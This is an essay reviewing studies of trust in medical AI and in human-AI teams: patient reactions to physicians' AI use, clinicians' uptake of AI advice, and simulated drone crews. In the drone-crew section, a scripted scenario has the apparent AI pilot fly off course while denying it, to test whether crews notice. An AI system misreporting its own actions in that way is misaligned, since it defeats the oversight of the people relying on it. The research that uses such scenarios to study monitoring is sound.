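Much medical AI advises physicians rather than patients. The 2019 studies suggested that this arrangement would cause little trouble, and people tend to say they are comfortable with it. University of Michigan Health's *The algorithm will see you now* reports that many respondents accepted AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker on its own.

Experiments that measure trust have often been less encouraging. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), participants all read the same medical advice, but with different labels. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was labeled "human + AI" than when it was labeled "human physician". *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* (2024) found that people trusted a doctor alone most,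 a doctor with an AI system less, and an AI system alone least.

The evidence is less clear on whether the amount of AI use matters. Chen and Cui showed 1,762 US adults the same doctor's profile with different descriptions of how much the doctor used AI. Moderate and extensive use lowered trust about equally, and trust was highest when the doctor was described as not using AI. But *More AI, Less Care-Seeking* (2026), a Chinese experiment on family doctors, found that people's intention to seek care held fairly steady at low levels of AI use and fell sharply once the AI became the main decision-maker. The US study suggests that any mention of AI use puts people off, while the Chinese study suggests that they mind mainly when the doctor no longer seems to be deciding.

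### What the AI does, and when the physician looks at it

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) thought that earlier results might conflict because physicians can use AI in very different ways (*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*). They wrote four eye consultations with the help of ophthalmologists: a screening for diabetic eye damage, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of disease risk from eye images, and a glaucoma check-up.

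In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined being the patient in all four scenarios. For one group, the physician read the retinal images without AI. For another, an AI highlighted features in the images ("descriptive support"). For the third, the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis ("diagnostic support"). The physician always made the final diagnosis and gave the advice, and participants never learned whether the AI had agreed.

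After each consultation, participants rated four things from 1 to 7: their trust in the medical decisions, how trustworthy the provider was, how much the provider would neglect their unique circumstances, and how likely they were to follow the advice. Schaffernak and colleagues predicted that ratings would be the same with descriptive support as with no AI, but worse on all four measures with diagnostic support.

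The prediction held for three of the four measures. Trust in the decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap between the two kinds of support was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Provider trustworthiness was lower with diagnostic support than with descriptive support (4.93 versus 5.40), and perceived uniqueness neglect was higher (3.24 versus 2.93). Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

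Many participants wrote that they feared the physician would rely too much on the AI, and some suggested that physicians should form their own view before looking at its output. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested this idea. It compared concurrent versions, in which the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together, with sequential versions, in which the physician assessed the images before consulting the AI.

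| How the physician used AI | Trust in decisions | Provider trustworthiness | Uniqueness neglect | Willingness to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive, concurrent | 5.51 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive, sequential | 5.54 | 5.51 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic, concurrent | 4.87 | 4.86 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic, sequential | 5.35 | 5.36 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

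When the physician reviewed the case and the AI's output together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the decisions by 0.64 points (about 0.7 standard deviations) compared with descriptive support, which highlights features. When the physician formed a view first, the gap was 0.19 points and not statistically significant. Timing had no such effect on trust when the support was descriptive, perhaps because the physician still had to draw the conclusion either way.

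Schaffernak and colleagues made the same predictions for the concurrent versions as they had earlier. These held fully for provider trustworthiness and uniqueness neglect, but only partly for the other two measures. Trust in the decisions was higher with descriptive support than without AI, although they had expected no difference. Willingness to follow the advice was lower with diagnostic than with descriptive support, but not significantly lower than without AI. They had not predicted how timing would change the effect of a suggested diagnosis, so that result needs to be replicated. The timing result was also not quite significant for willingness to follow the advice (*p* = 0.07).

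Many participants were employees studying part-time, and the average age was about 25, so few are likely to have had glaucoma. The researchers excluded people who misremembered how the physician had used AI, including 189 of 850 respondents in the second experiment. With these people included, the pattern in the second experiment was the same, but the effect on uniqueness neglect in the first experiment was no longer significant.

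Trust fell more clearly than willingness to follow the advice, which fits the distinction between trust and reliance. Every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action, and a patient who doubts the process may still follow the advice to be safe. Schaffernak and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which people trusted an AI's reading less than a physician's but were willing to follow its recommendation to have a biopsy. They suspect that distrust would matter more if the advice were to do nothing. A patient with a lung mass might therefore accept an AI-assisted recommendation to have a biopsy but reject one to wait, even if both were equally well founded.

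These experiments provide little direct evidence about trust in subjective decisions. Whether a retina is detached can be checked against a reference answer, and the AI never recommended a treatment. People trusted the AI less when it named the disease than when it only described the eye, though naming the disease is still a largely objective task. They might object more if the AI also advised surgery, but the experiments did not test this.

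It is also unclear what reassured people about the sequential versions, because the physician both formed an assessment and told the patient about it before consulting the AI. One participant said they were comfortable with the AI "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". If hearing the physician's opinion first is what reassures patients, a physician could gain the same trust by privately glancing at the AI's answer, announcing a diagnosis and then consulting the AI openly. The physician's judgment would be no more independent than if they had openly consulted the AI first.

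### When the AI disagrees

Stating an opinion first makes any later disagreement visible. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a study of the effects of such disagreement, led by researchers at Penn State University. The researchers offered 135 US adults a short online therapy session about their daily stresses. The therapist, "Dr. Alex", used cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior, and concluded that this approach would suit the participant. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

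When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot. The researchers instructed it to play a human doctor because real doctors could not have given so many people a consistent session. The study therefore shows how people reacted when one AI system agreed or disagreed with another, and it is only indirect evidence about human physicians. Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, which makes it more plausible that they would occur with a real doctor. But people can find a chatbot human-like without believing it is a person. The researchers also could not randomly assign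 who found Dr. Alex human-like, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they took the disagreement.

The topic suits a study of subjective decisions better than the eye consultations do, because whether a stressed but otherwise healthy person should try a particular therapy depends partly on what they want from it.

### The price of an independent opinion

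A second opinion is useful partly because it can differ from the first. An AI that always agreed with the physician would reveal none of the physician's mistakes. Suppose instead that a physician and an AI each choose correctly between two diagnoses for 80 of every 100 patients, and that their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 68 patients and be right about 64 of them, or 94%. They will disagree on the other 32, and the physician will be wrong about 16 of those. Taking another look at these 32 patients would therefore cover 16 of the physician's 20 mistakes, even though the AI has not made the physician any more accurate overall.

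A patient is therefore right to become less certain after a disagreement. In the example, their confidence should fall from 80% to 50%. Thinking the doctor lazy is harder to justify, since asking for a second opinion takes extra work. This judgment may come from a suspicion that the doctor is handing the job to a machine, similar to the German participants' fear of over-reliance.

If patients trust a physician less when an AI disagrees with the physician, physicians have a reason to avoid consulting one, to keep its opinion from the patient, or to choose one that rarely disagrees. Each choice would protect the patient's trust by making the second opinion worse or hiding it. Physicians also have to consider how their colleagues will judge them for using AI.

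Cheng Chen, first author of the Penn State study, suggests that doctors communicate disagreement implicitly, for instance by saying that one of their tools has highlighted some points worth exploring together. This might keep the conversation calm, but the patient may not realise that the AI recommended something else. S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author, suggests pointing out the disagreement and explaining it. The doctor might say that the AI learned from mostly white, Western patients and may not fit this one. Sundar's advice seems better, provided the explanation is true. Otherwise, doctors could keep patients' trust without earning it by always giving a reason to dismiss the AI.

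Physicians who form an opinion before seeing an AI's advice may also be blamed less for overruling it. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a mock malpractice study in which a physician disagreed with correct AI advice about a scan. Laypeople judged the physician more harshly when the physician had read the scan only once, after seeing the advice, than when the physician had first read it alone. But neither the German experiments nor the Penn State study tested a human physician who gives an opinion, reveals that the AI disagrees and explains why.

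When the decision is subjective, such a conversation could limit the damage and also show the patient that there is a choice. If the physician would biopsy the lung mass now and the AI advises waiting, one of them may have the cancer risk wrong, and the physician should check that first. If their risk estimates match, they disagree about how to weigh the risks. That gives the patient good reason to be unsure what to do, but not to think less of the physician for showing them the choice.

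## From reading scans to advising on treatment: does clinicians' acceptance carry over?

A radiologist who lets an AI system mark suspicious areas on a scan may still refuse AI advice on how to treat what the scan shows. This matters now that clinicians can ask a chatbot built on a large language model about almost any decision. Lay people tend to trust AI less when a task seems subjective. Clinicians know more about the decisions involved and can more easily spot bad advice, but they also have to answer for following it.

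### Checking a scan and checking a prescription

Some of the best evidence for imaging AI comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with over 105,000 women. According to Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب* ("Artificial intelligence in medicine"), screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5 without it, and radiologists had about 44% less reading to do. In follow-up results published in 2026, sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Researchers can calculate sensitivity because a cancer that screening misses often becomes apparent before the woman's next appointment.

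Suppose a physician asks an AI which drug to add for a patient whose diabetes is poorly controlled. Several drugs would lower blood sugar, and they differ in price, side effects, effect on weight and whether the patient has to inject them. A blood test three months later will show whether the chosen drug worked, but not whether another would have suited the patient better. As with the lung biopsy, the physician can check part of the advice, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug, but the rest depends largely on which drawbacks the patient minds most.

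### Who uses AI for what

*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 67 nonprofit health systems in which imaging and radiology were the most common areas of active or planned AI use. The next most common were tools built into the patient record, such as sepsis warnings, and software that drafts notes by listening to appointments.

Surveys of individual clinicians are less one-sided. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. Business Standard's *Indian clinicians trust AI more than global peers, but use it less* gives the figures on clinical decisions. Gallup surveyed 1,007 clinicians (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented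 Intelligence* included 1,692 physicians. Bagla and colleagues sent a survey to all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who care for hospital inpatients) at one US academic centre, and 54 replied.

| Who replied | Task | Share using AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors (Gallup) | Finding information about medications | 78% |
| Primary care doctors (Gallup) | Reviewing test results or imaging | 53% |
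| Hospitalists at one US centre | Determining testing or treatment options | 57% |
| US physicians | Summarizing research and standards of care | nearly 40% |
| Doctors in 118 countries | Decisions and second opinions on complex cases, using clinical AI tools | 25% |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the tasks, because each survey worded its questions differently and many primary care doctors rarely read scans. Looking up a drug's side effects also differs greatly from asking which drug to prescribe. Still, the table does not suggest that clinicians have accepted AI for images and rejected it for treatment. Imaging leads among the AI tools that hospitals choose to buy, and hospitals can ask vendors for figures like those from Sweden, whereas a clinician who wants advice on a drug can simply open a chatbot.

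Use is also a poor guide to trust. In Elsevier's survey, only 37% of clinicians overall and 19% of those in the United States called AI tools trustworthy, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. Yet over 80% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey used AI professionally. The samples differ, but many American physicians evidently use AI they would not call trustworthy. That may be reasonable, since much of the use is for documentation, where a physician can correct a bad draft before it does harm.

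### The 74% who fear a loss of skill

Clinicians' fear that AI will erode their skills may not mean they resist using it. TechTarget's *Survey* reports on a March 2026 poll of 203 physicians and 152 nurses by the research firm Ipsos. Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells reference tools to clinicians, published the poll. In it, 74% expected loss of skill to be one of the greatest risks of relying on AI too much, and the same share named hallucinations (statements that an AI makes up) as a major concern. Yet 48% used generative AI, which produces text or images, every day.

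So the respondents were worried about overreliance, but a physician can have that worry and still use AI for treatment decisions. The American Medical Association found a higher figure, 88%, but this included physicians who were only "mildly" concerned. The worry also applies to imaging, since a radiologist who stops looking closely at scans can lose skill just as a physician who stops thinking about drugs can.

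Physicians' organizations objected more publicly that autumn to claims of AI's superiority. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in September that AI alone would probably outperform physicians at cognitive tasks, even those who used AI. At a summit in Washington later that month, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also relayed a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that diagnosing or prescribing without at least checking AI would now be malpractice.

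Six of the largest US physician organizations replied within two days in a joint *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026). They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust", but also that AI had "tremendous potential". They objected to ranking AI above physicians and to pressure to consult it. A physician who regularly asks a chatbot about drugs could still agree with the whole statement. The organizations have an interest in how highly the public values physicians, and the AI companies that helped sponsor the summit, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have an interest in how highly it values AI.

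### Why acceptance might not carry over

A good record at reading scans is weak evidence that an AI gives good treatment advice, and the two jobs often fall to different systems, a specialized image reader and a general language model. The American Medical Association took a similar view in its October 2026 framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that clinicians should first identify the function an AI performs, then look for evidence that it can perform that function in their own patients and setting.

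This argument is weaker when one model does both jobs. We trust a surgeon's advice on whether to operate partly because the surgeon operates well, even though advising and operating are different skills. Likewise, a model that correctly answers hundreds of checkable questions about diabetes drugs deserves some trust on the questions that can't be checked. Its correct answers show that its information about the drugs is reliable, but not that its advice will reflect how the patient would weigh their drawbacks.

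Success in treatment is also harder to measure. Researchers could randomly assign physicians to work with or without AI advice and compare how their patients do. But they would first have to decide whether to count blood sugar, weight, cost or patient satisfaction, and an AI might do well on one of these and badly on another.

Without such results, physicians tend to judge the advice by what they already know. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, interviewed 22 US physicians who had tried ChatGPT-4 on three mock cases. They describe the physician as a "filter" who uses clinical knowledge and experience to decide which parts of the output are relevant. Physicians who know less about the subject need the advice more but are less able to filter it.

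Treatment advice also contains value judgments, which can be hard to see. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), the tests and referrals that language models recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. The models may have been wasteful, or the physicians may have tested too little. The answer depends partly on how much a small chance of catching a disease early is worth.

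Advertisements can influence which drugs AI models recommend, even when the advice still looks sound. Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked 12 large language models to choose among four named drugs for a patient, with or without an advertisement for one of them. According to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026), the models chose the advertised drug 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. The advertisement made no clear difference when the advertised drug was a worse treatment. A test that only checked whether the advice was medically acceptable could therefore miss the influence.

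Doctors also worry that general advice will not fit a particular patient. Shanghai Observer's *信医生，还是信AI?* (2026) ("Trust the doctor or trust AI?") reports a small Chinese survey in which 81% of 75 doctors, mostly in community clinics, named lack of individualization as a main risk of the AI health advice that patients bring them. This is the doctors' version of uniqueness neglect, though it concerns patients' use of AI rather than the doctors' own.

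Imaging involves value judgments too. Someone has to decide how suspicious an area must look before the AI flags it, and a lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. A hospital can count both, so it knows roughly what it is choosing, but nobody can count how much a patient should dislike needles.

Finally, the clinician remains answerable for the decision. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, described the legal risk of following an AI that departs from the standard of care, meaning what competent physicians would normally do. Littrell also reports his point. Nobody sues if the patient does well, but if the patient does badly, the physician can be sued for departing from the standard. Ignoring the AI and following the standard is safer for the physician, so the law discourages physicians from following AI when its advice would change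 what they do.

Radiologists are also accountable for their decisions, but they can look at the area the AI flagged and decide whether they see a mass. A physician who follows an unusual drug recommendation may have no comparable evidence to point to. In November 2026 the American Medical Association resolved to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to follow AI, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would address the fear that ignoring AI will itself become malpractice, but would do little for a physician who follows unusual AI advice that turns out to be wrong.

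Better trials could reduce doubts about the evidence, but they would not settle whose preferences the advice should reflect or who is liable when it goes wrong. Those two questions therefore seem to be the more lasting obstacles.

### Evidence that clinicians do accept the advice

Clinicians might hesitate over treatment advice for these reasons, but several studies suggest that many do not. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the AI's recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought the advice came from AI or from a human specialist.

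This is evidence about reliance as well as attitude. It is somewhat surprising because medical faculty are experts, and the medical reference service epocrates summarizes an argument that algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. Perhaps the faculty judged the recommendations on their content, as the physicians whom Kerman and colleagues interviewed described doing, so the label made little difference.

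The result is evidence against the idea that physicians reject advice simply because an AI wrote it. It does not show that acceptance has carried over from imaging, because the study compared an AI with a human specialist, not one task with another. Whether physicians make better decisions with AI is a separate question.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated answers to 25 dilemmas from their own practice. One dilemma, described in MedINT's *Clinical Evidence is Growing Rapidly, and AI May Make It Even Harder* (2026), was whether to give medication to a pregnant woman with a rare clotting disorder before her caesarean. The physicians first put their questions to three AI models and rated the answers on a 5-point scale, knowing they came from AI. Later, they rated answers written by either an AI or a human without knowing which. Across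 100 answers, the median ratings were similar in the two stages (*p* = 0.90).

Knowing that an answer came from AI therefore seems to have made little difference. But the second stage included human answers, so the two stages differed in who wrote the answers as well as in what the physicians knew. With only 100 answers, the researchers could also have missed a small difference.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues also found that the physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited in the answers. This makes their acceptance less reassuring. If they were just as satisfied with answers that cited irrelevant papers, a hospital cannot use their ratings to decide which tool to trust.

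MedINT, which sells a competing product and whose staff collaborated on the study, claims in its press release that satisfaction was unrelated to the answers' factual accuracy and clinical appropriateness. The paper does not support this claim, because Ben Shitrit and colleagues state that they did not evaluate clinical accuracy.

Bagla and colleagues surveyed hospitalists about their use of AI at work. Their hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, but 36 of the 54 who replied used one, usually OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical professionals that draws on journals and guidelines. Of those 36, 31 used AI to determine testing or treatment options, and the same number used it to list possible diagnoses. If treatment advice were much less acceptable to them than diagnostic advice, we would expect fewer to use AI for testing or treatment than for diagnosis.

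Most of them used AI rarely for any given task, which Bagla and colleagues defined as up to a quarter of the time. The survey also combined testing and treatment in one question and did not ask about imaging. Of the 18 who avoided AI, 14 preferred other resources, such as the research database PubMed, and 7 had concerns about accuracy, so objecting to advice from machines was not their main reason.

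The most direct comparison between reading images and deciding treatment comes from patients. In a separate survey that Thompson describes, Gallup asked 5,330 US adults whether they would be comfortable with AI reviewing their medical images and with AI making decisions about their medication.

| Arrangement | Comfortable for images | Comfortable for medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides, but a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
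| Doctor decides with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| No doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Among patients, the task made a difference of 2 to 7 percentage points, while removing the doctor made a difference of about 40 points. Clinicians, too, may care less about whether AI is advising on a scan or a drug than about whether they can overrule it. But clinicians, unlike patients, can be sued for malpractice if they accept the wrong advice, so they might distinguish more sharply between the two tasks.

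### What colleagues think of a doctor who asks AI

A clinician can find AI advice useful and still think less of another clinician for using it. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this at Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore with 276 clinicians, about two-thirds of them physicians. Each read one of three versions of a story in which a physician assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar.

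One version did not mention AI. In another, the physician used generative AI as the primary tool for making the decision, and in the third, only to verify a decision. The clinicians then rated the physician's skill and competence from 1 to 7 and the patient's overall healthcare experience from 1 to 5.

| How the physician used AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Healthcare experience (1–5) |
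|---|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the primary tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated a physician who relied on AI 2.14 points lower for clinical skill than one who did not mention AI. This difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change of a few words. When the physician used AI only to verify the decision, the penalty was less than half as large, at 0.94 points. The recommended drug was the same, so the clinicians were judging the physician rather than the prescription.

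Some of the penalty may be reasonable, because choosing a diabetes drug is routine for many physicians, and one who needs AI to do it might know less. The experiment cannot show whether colleagues would be as harsh about a rare disease, or about a radiologist who used AI to read a scan. It also did not include a physician who consulted a human specialist or a textbook. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who sought advice of any kind seemed less competent to others, so part of the penalty may be for asking for help.

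The 276 participants were also volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, and may have held stronger views than those who ignored the invitation. They took part in August and September 2024, when fewer physicians used AI than do now. Bagla and colleagues cite American Medical Association surveys in which use rose from 38% of physicians in 2023 to 66% in 2024, and Littrell reports 81% for 2026. Yang and colleagues expect the perception to change.

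### Private use and public reluctance

The Johns Hopkins clinicians rated the usefulness of generative AI for making accurate clinical assessments at an average of 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and at 4.96 if an institution had customized it. These ratings hardly depended on which story they had read. Their view of the tool was consistent with their view of the physician because the two were separate judgments.

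Colleagues who see a physician consult AI have to guess why. Suppose half of all physicians are strong and half are weaker, and that the strong ones openly consult AI in 20% of routine cases and the weaker ones in 60%. A colleague who sees a physician consult AI in a routine case should then infer a 75% chance that the physician is one of the weaker ones, even if the AI's advice is excellent.

If open use becomes normal and the figures rise to 80% and 90%, the chance falls to 53%, and colleagues can infer almost nothing about a physician's skill from the fact that they consult AI. But if strong physicians consult AI in private to protect their reputations, their colleagues will not learn how common it is, and the penalty will last longer than the facts justify.

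Physicians can easily use AI in private. The hospitalists' chatbots were freely available without their hospital's approval, and a physician can type a question between patients without anyone noticing. The label experiment and the blinded ratings also asked physicians to judge advice, not to take it in front of colleagues. These studies could therefore find high acceptance even in a profession where open use carries a penalty.

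Physicians may also overestimate how much patients object. In the Gallup surveys, 56% of patients were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a doctor could override, but only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be. Thompson calls this a 20-percentage-point gap, but the first figure is a share of patients and the second a share of doctors. If the 56% holds for a typical doctor's patients, nearly two-thirds of doctors didn't realize that most of their patients would be comfortable. Doctors do have some reason for caution, because in experiments, patients trusted a doctor less after learning that the doctor used AI.

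Hidden use is also bad for patients. If a physician does not record that an AI suggested the diabetes drug, the hospital cannot compare such prescriptions with others to look for bias. Hospitals could make use more open by providing an approved tool and expecting everyone to record when they consult it, so that physicians who did would no longer stand out. The Johns Hopkins clinicians rated a customized system higher, which suggests that they might welcome such a tool, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether a physician who used one would keep the respect of other clinicians.

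## Simulated drone crews: trust and team performance

Much of the evidence on trust and performance in human-AI teams comes from students flying simulated aircraft or playing similar games, because a simulator can score every mission. Hospitals rarely measure how well a physician and an AI decide together. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams and found that performance was the most common subject, followed by trust. A large share of the studies came from games, aviation and defence, though a fair number came from healthcare.

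### Trust in human teams

Human teams provide a benchmark. *Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a correlation of 0.30 between members' trust in one another and team performance. If both follow a bell curve, a team with above-average trust has about a 60% chance of performing above average. *Team trust and team performance* (Morrissette) found a similar correlation of 0.34 across 84 studies of real teams in education and other organisations.

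The relationship between trust and team performance was stronger in teams whose members depended more on each other's work and differed more in skill or authority. ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary for managers, adds that trust matters least where people can work fairly independently.

This fits the usual explanation of how trust helps. People who trust a teammate spend less time monitoring them, share more information with them and are more willing to depend on them. A surgeon who trusts the anaesthetist can watch the incision instead of the monitors, and will admit to nicking a blood vessel while there is still time to respond. Someone who could do the whole job alone gains little from trusting a teammate, and the surgeon gains only if the anaesthetist is paying attention.

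Team members may also come to trust each other because their team does well. When De Jong and colleagues accounted for past performance, trust and performance were still related. Trust in human teams is therefore probably more than a by-product of earlier success, although something else, such as good communication, could still produce both trust and good performance.

### The pilot in the other room

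In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied 22 crews that photographed targets from a simulated drone. Each crew had a pilot and two human participants, mostly in their early twenties, who served as navigator and photographer. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot what speed and altitude each target required. The photographer negotiated the final settings with the pilot, took the picture and reported whether it was good.

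The pilot was a trained experimenter in another room, though the participants believed it was an AI. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, and it lets them control how the "AI" behaves and when it fails. The crew communicated only by text. The pilot used a limited vocabulary like that of a real program from an earlier experiment, and the participants worked from templates of permitted messages. Some of their distrust may therefore be a reaction to the pilot's stilted language, which would be less of a problem with a current language model.

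Each crew flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, over two sessions a week or two apart. The researchers sometimes made a display lose its data or made the pilot misunderstand a message. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying that it was doing so.

Crews began each mission with 1,000 points and lost some for missing targets, for time spent in alarm states and, most heavily, for taking good photographs too slowly. A separate score measured how quickly they dealt with each target. McNeese and colleagues used these two scores and the number of failures each crew overcame to sort the crews into low, medium and high performers. They left out two crews that scored well but overcame few failures.

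After the fourth and tenth missions, the participants rated 25 statements adapted from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's work on trust. Several describe the behaviours through which trust is thought to help. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | About the pilot | About the human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on them | 4.18 | 3.30 |
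| I would give them a critical task even if I could not monitor them | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| I would let them have complete control over my task | 2.30 | 2.91 |

Participants wanted to monitor the pilot more than each other, and were less willing to depend on it.

### A weak link between trust and performance

McNeese and colleagues conclude that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing crews did. But the groups differed significantly on only one statement about the pilot, which concerned whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Average agreement was 3.31 in low-, 4.35 in medium- and 3.79 in high-performing crews, and only the difference between low and medium was significant. With 25 statements and three pairs of groups, there were 75 possible comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance even if trust were unrelated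 to performance.

Trust between the two humans tracked performance more closely. Low-performing crews responded differently from at least one other group to five statements about the human teammate. For example, agreement with a statement about wanting to keep an eye on the teammate was 4.00 in low-performing crews, 3.40 in medium-performing crews and 2.50 in high-performing crews. The overall pattern across the statements is unlikely to be due to chance, but it mostly concerns trust between people.

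Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, and the decline did not clearly depend on how well a crew performed. Even the high performers enjoyed working with the pilot less by the end.

This fall in trust may have been reasonable. Participants filled in the last questionnaire soon after the cyberattack, during which the pilot flew off course and denied it. Only 41% of crews dealt with the attack successfully, which required the navigator or photographer to notice where the drone was going and report it. A crew that trusted the pilot enough to stop monitoring it would have been more likely to miss the attack. Physicians who trust an AI too much to check its advice could likewise miss its errors.

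### Did trust come first?

McNeese and colleagues write at one point that low trust "causes team performance issues", but elsewhere they call the direction of causation an open question. Their later journal article, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021), describes the link as an association, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

Poor results can lower trust. A crew that keeps missing photographs because the pilot misunderstands its messages has good reason to trust the pilot less. The way the researchers grouped the crews makes this more likely, because some of the failures they counted were the pilot's own. A crew that could not overcome those failures ranked lower and also saw more of them. A navigator who writes clear messages could also improve both performance and trust, by getting better photographs and giving the pilot less to misunderstand.

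Crews had already flown four missions before anyone asked about trust, so the timing of the questionnaires does not show whether trust led to better performance or followed from it. A better test would compare crews with similar results in the first four missions and check whether those with more trust did better in the next six. McNeese and colleagues do not report such a test, and with 22 crews it would be imprecise. It would also leave the clear-writing navigator as a possible explanation. An experiment that changed only trust would provide stronger evidence.

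### Training that raised trust, and training that raised performance

Johnson, Demir and colleagues came close to doing this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021). They used the same simulator, again with a hidden human pilot, and assigned ten crews to each of three kinds of training.

One group received ordinary training. Another received coordination training, in which the pilot set an example during a practice mission by sending or requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The third received calibration training, in which researchers told crews to expect mistakes from the AI because it was still in development, and that they would need to be persistent. When the pilot was slow to reply during practice, a researcher told the crew to send the message again.

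All the crews then flew five missions. The table compares each special kind of training with ordinary training.

| Outcome | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's own failures | Better (*p* = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Dealing with targets quickly | Better (*p* = 0.007) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.173) |
| Agreeing "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference (*p* = 0.164) | Higher (*p* = 0.002) |

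Coordination training improved crews' performance but did not clearly raise their trust. Crews given calibration training kept higher trust, with no clear improvement in performance. Johnson and colleagues had expected calibration training to help crews overcome the pilot's failures, because crews would expect mistakes and keep trying, but coordination training helped instead. Neither training helped when the equipment failed, perhaps because crews then had to find new ways to share information.

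The crews with coordination training also sent each other more information per request. Trust is supposed to help teams partly by encouraging members to share information, so these crews seem to have gained a benefit of trust by learning the habit directly. A hospital could similarly train staff to tell an AI system about a patient's allergies early, whether or not they trust its advice.

This is some of the best evidence that raising trust does not automatically raise performance. It doesn't show that trust has no effect, because ten crews per group are too few to detect a small benefit. The calibration crews' speed fell between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Trust also did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence, so the training may not have changed trust very much.

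Trust also had little chance to matter in this task because only the pilot could fly the drone. A crew that distrusted the pilot still had to rely on it or give up. Trust might matter more for a physician, who can ignore an AI's advice.

### When the AI knows only part of the answer

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) used a real AI. They asked 81 student teams to choose the best of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The task was a "hidden profile", in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. But everyone had read about Gamma's weaknesses and the others' strengths, while six of Gamma's strengths were scattered among the members. Teams usually had to pool what they knew to see that Gamma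 was best.

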